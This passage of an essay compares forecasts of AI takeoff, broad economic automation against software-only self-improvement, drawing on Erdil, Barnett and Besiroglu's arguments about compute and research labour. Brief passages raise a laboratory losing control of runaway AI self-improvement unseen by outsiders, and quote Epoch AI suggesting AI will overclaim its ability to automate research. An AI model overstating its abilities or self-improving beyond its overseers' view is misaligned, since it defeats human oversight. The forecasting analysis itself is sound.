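Erdil and Barnett expect economic growth to accelerate first. Their first argument is that formal research and development (R&D) seems to have contributed little to past growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that private R&D added about 0.2 percentage points to annual American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Adding public R&D brings this to roughly 0.4 points, about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour. Around half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread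 of existing knowledge.

Erdil and Barnett conclude that the greatest gains will come from automating ordinary work. They estimate that a 1% increase in all labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D. The larger economy could then invest in more machines and chips, which would speed up AI. They call this a "general automation explosion".

Erdil and Barnett's own figures can also support the opposite conclusion, that AI workers should start in research. By their account, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. If a 1% increase in all labour costs 20 times as much but achieves only five times as much, a dollar of extra labour does about four times as much good in research as elsewhere. The first AI workers would then be most valuable to society as researchers, and most of the gains would come later from the far more numerous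 other jobs. Their partial answer is that companies capture only a small part of the benefit of their research, so they have less reason to put AI there. But an AI company that wants to beat its rivals has a strong reason to automate its own laboratory, whatever the rest of the economy gains.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate. They judged that only six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks, and only one of the five most important, require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. They think that by the time AI could do the whole job, it would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. This argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for AI research, where nobody has to handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples. Erdil makes a more relevant argument in a separate essay, that an AI researcher's real working environment is messy and that writing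 code and interpreting experiments are only part of the job.

The most serious disagreement is about how much AI research depends on experiments. Erdil and Barnett accept that a self-sustaining software explosion would be about as likely as not if the research needed only researchers. But they think it also needs computing power for experiments, and that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power may well be below 1. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, they say, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

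In the standard formula, if labour and compute matter equally at the start and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7, even an infinite number of researchers could make research only about five times faster. Davidson and Houlden's median forecast is that research will speed up eightfold as soon as AI takes it over. These can't both be right, but the 0.7 figure comes from manufacturing and may not apply to AI research, for which Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate.

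The indirect evidence is mixed. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu noted that algorithms have tended to improve about as fast as hardware, that the important advances come mostly from laboratories with a lot of chips, and that many of these advances were ways to use chips better. Patel replied that OpenAI had once overtaken DeepMind with far less compute. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of the compute they would still make a third of the progress. Erdil answered that these researchers are imagining a shortage in their own team, while the rest of the industry goes on making discoveries they can use. Nobody knows what would happen if the whole industry had a thirtieth of the compute.

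Besiroglu also rejects the phrase "intelligence explosion" because he thinks the Industrial Revolution took much more than horsepower. He told Patel that the phrase was like calling that revolution a "horsepower explosion". The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that intelligence alone would accelerate growth. It applies less to runaway self-improvement, since a single laboratory could lose control of its research without any change in farming or the law.

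The two sides partly agree. In a LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a co-author of the essay wrote that AI would eventually match or surpass people at practically everything. Erdil told Patel that a city of robot factories in the desert looked much more plausible than a software-only singularity. Besiroglu said the chance of a software-only singularity would be "quite high" if AI reached human level by 2027, because AI could only have advanced that quickly if software progress had been very fast.

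### What would count against each side

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expressed his doubts as a testable prediction. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, progress in AI algorithms would become ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. If that happened, the main argument for the broad-automation view would fail.

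The rough doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic is slight evidence for that, since faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. But a doubling is far short of a tenfold increase, and compute was still growing at its usual rapid pace, so the finding doesn't show what would happen on fixed hardware. The rapid rise in the share of research that Claude leads is a bigger problem for Erdil, who had expected AI research to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Still, on 9 October 2026 Epoch AI's answer to whether AI could automate AI research was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

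Besiroglu named other things that would change his mind. One was an AI that could finish a video game that came out after its training and that nobody had written about online. He chose a game because it requires sight, memory and planning over many hours in an unfamiliar setting. Another was OpenAI taking in something like $500 billion in revenue.

The self-improvement side has published no comparable bet, but its argument implies one. If AI did nearly all the research in a leading laboratory and progress still rose and fell with the supply of chips, the software loop would be too weak to outpace industry. It would also count against this view if AI replaced large numbers of office workers, drivers and builders while laboratories still depended on human researchers, because AI research would then be one of the last jobs to be automated.

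### What turns on the choice of definition

People who disagree about the date of the singularity may be forecasting different events. Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years from April 2025. He estimated that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and asked when AI would earn that much. If the chipmaker Nvidia's sales continued to grow at the same percentage rate, they would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000, and gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance.

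That date is closer to the growth sense, though automating remote work wouldn't be enough to double industry every year. That would also take robots and years of building. For the self-improvement sense, Erdil gave a low probability, the 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration, rather than a later date. Benjamin Todd, by contrast, thought it plausible that Anthropic's research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. If robots could also do every physical job by that time, which hardly anyone expects, industry would complete its first doubling around 2032 in Binder's model. Two people who date the singularity to 2028 and to the 2040s might therefore agree about both AI research and factories.

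Erdil had a second reason for a late date. He assumed that AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced, and estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equal to only four million brains by his estimate. Supply has grown quickly since, and in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computers then being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. An agent may do less work than a person, but a shortage of chips no longer looks like a reason to expect decades of delay.

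The definition also determines which warning signs matter. If broad automation comes first, the public will see the change coming, because machines will displace workers on a large scale well before growth explodes. Erdil and Barnett therefore think that tests of ordinary office skills matter more than tests of research ability, and they expect public opinion about AI to have shifted profoundly by the time growth explodes. If self-improvement comes first, the decisive months could pass inside one company, with no effect on wages or electricity use. The useful signs would be how much research AI does, how fast software improves on the same chips, and how many systems reviewers have fallen behind by. Outsiders can't see any of these unless companies give them access.

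A government that watches only for runaway AI self-improvement could miss a rival's accelerating industrial growth. The Forethought podcast raises the possibility that an authoritarian state loses the race to build human-level AI but wins the race to industrial dominance, perhaps because it can mobilise factories more easily. Such a state could copy or buy AI that was a year or two out of date and still outgrow everyone else, and rankings of the best AI models would not show that growth.

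The two definitions also differ in which limits could stop the process. Robots of a fixed design can keep multiplying however hard new ideas are to find, but they need minerals, permits and power. Software improving on fixed chips needs no new power stations, but would stop improving when researchers ran out of improvements to make. These limits stay separate only if research can progress without more experiments. If Erdil is right that it can't, self-improvement will soon need more chips and electricity, and a singularity in the self-improvement sense will have to wait for at least some of the growth that defines the other sense.

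Whether AI could improve rapidly without broader growth therefore depends mainly on how well researchers can substitute for compute. AI laboratories may already have relevant data. Besiroglu told Patel that some of them run several training teams with different numbers of people and chips, but as far as he knew, none had published the results. He doubted that even these results would settle the question, because no company has yet had a reason to multiply its researchers many times over without adding chips.
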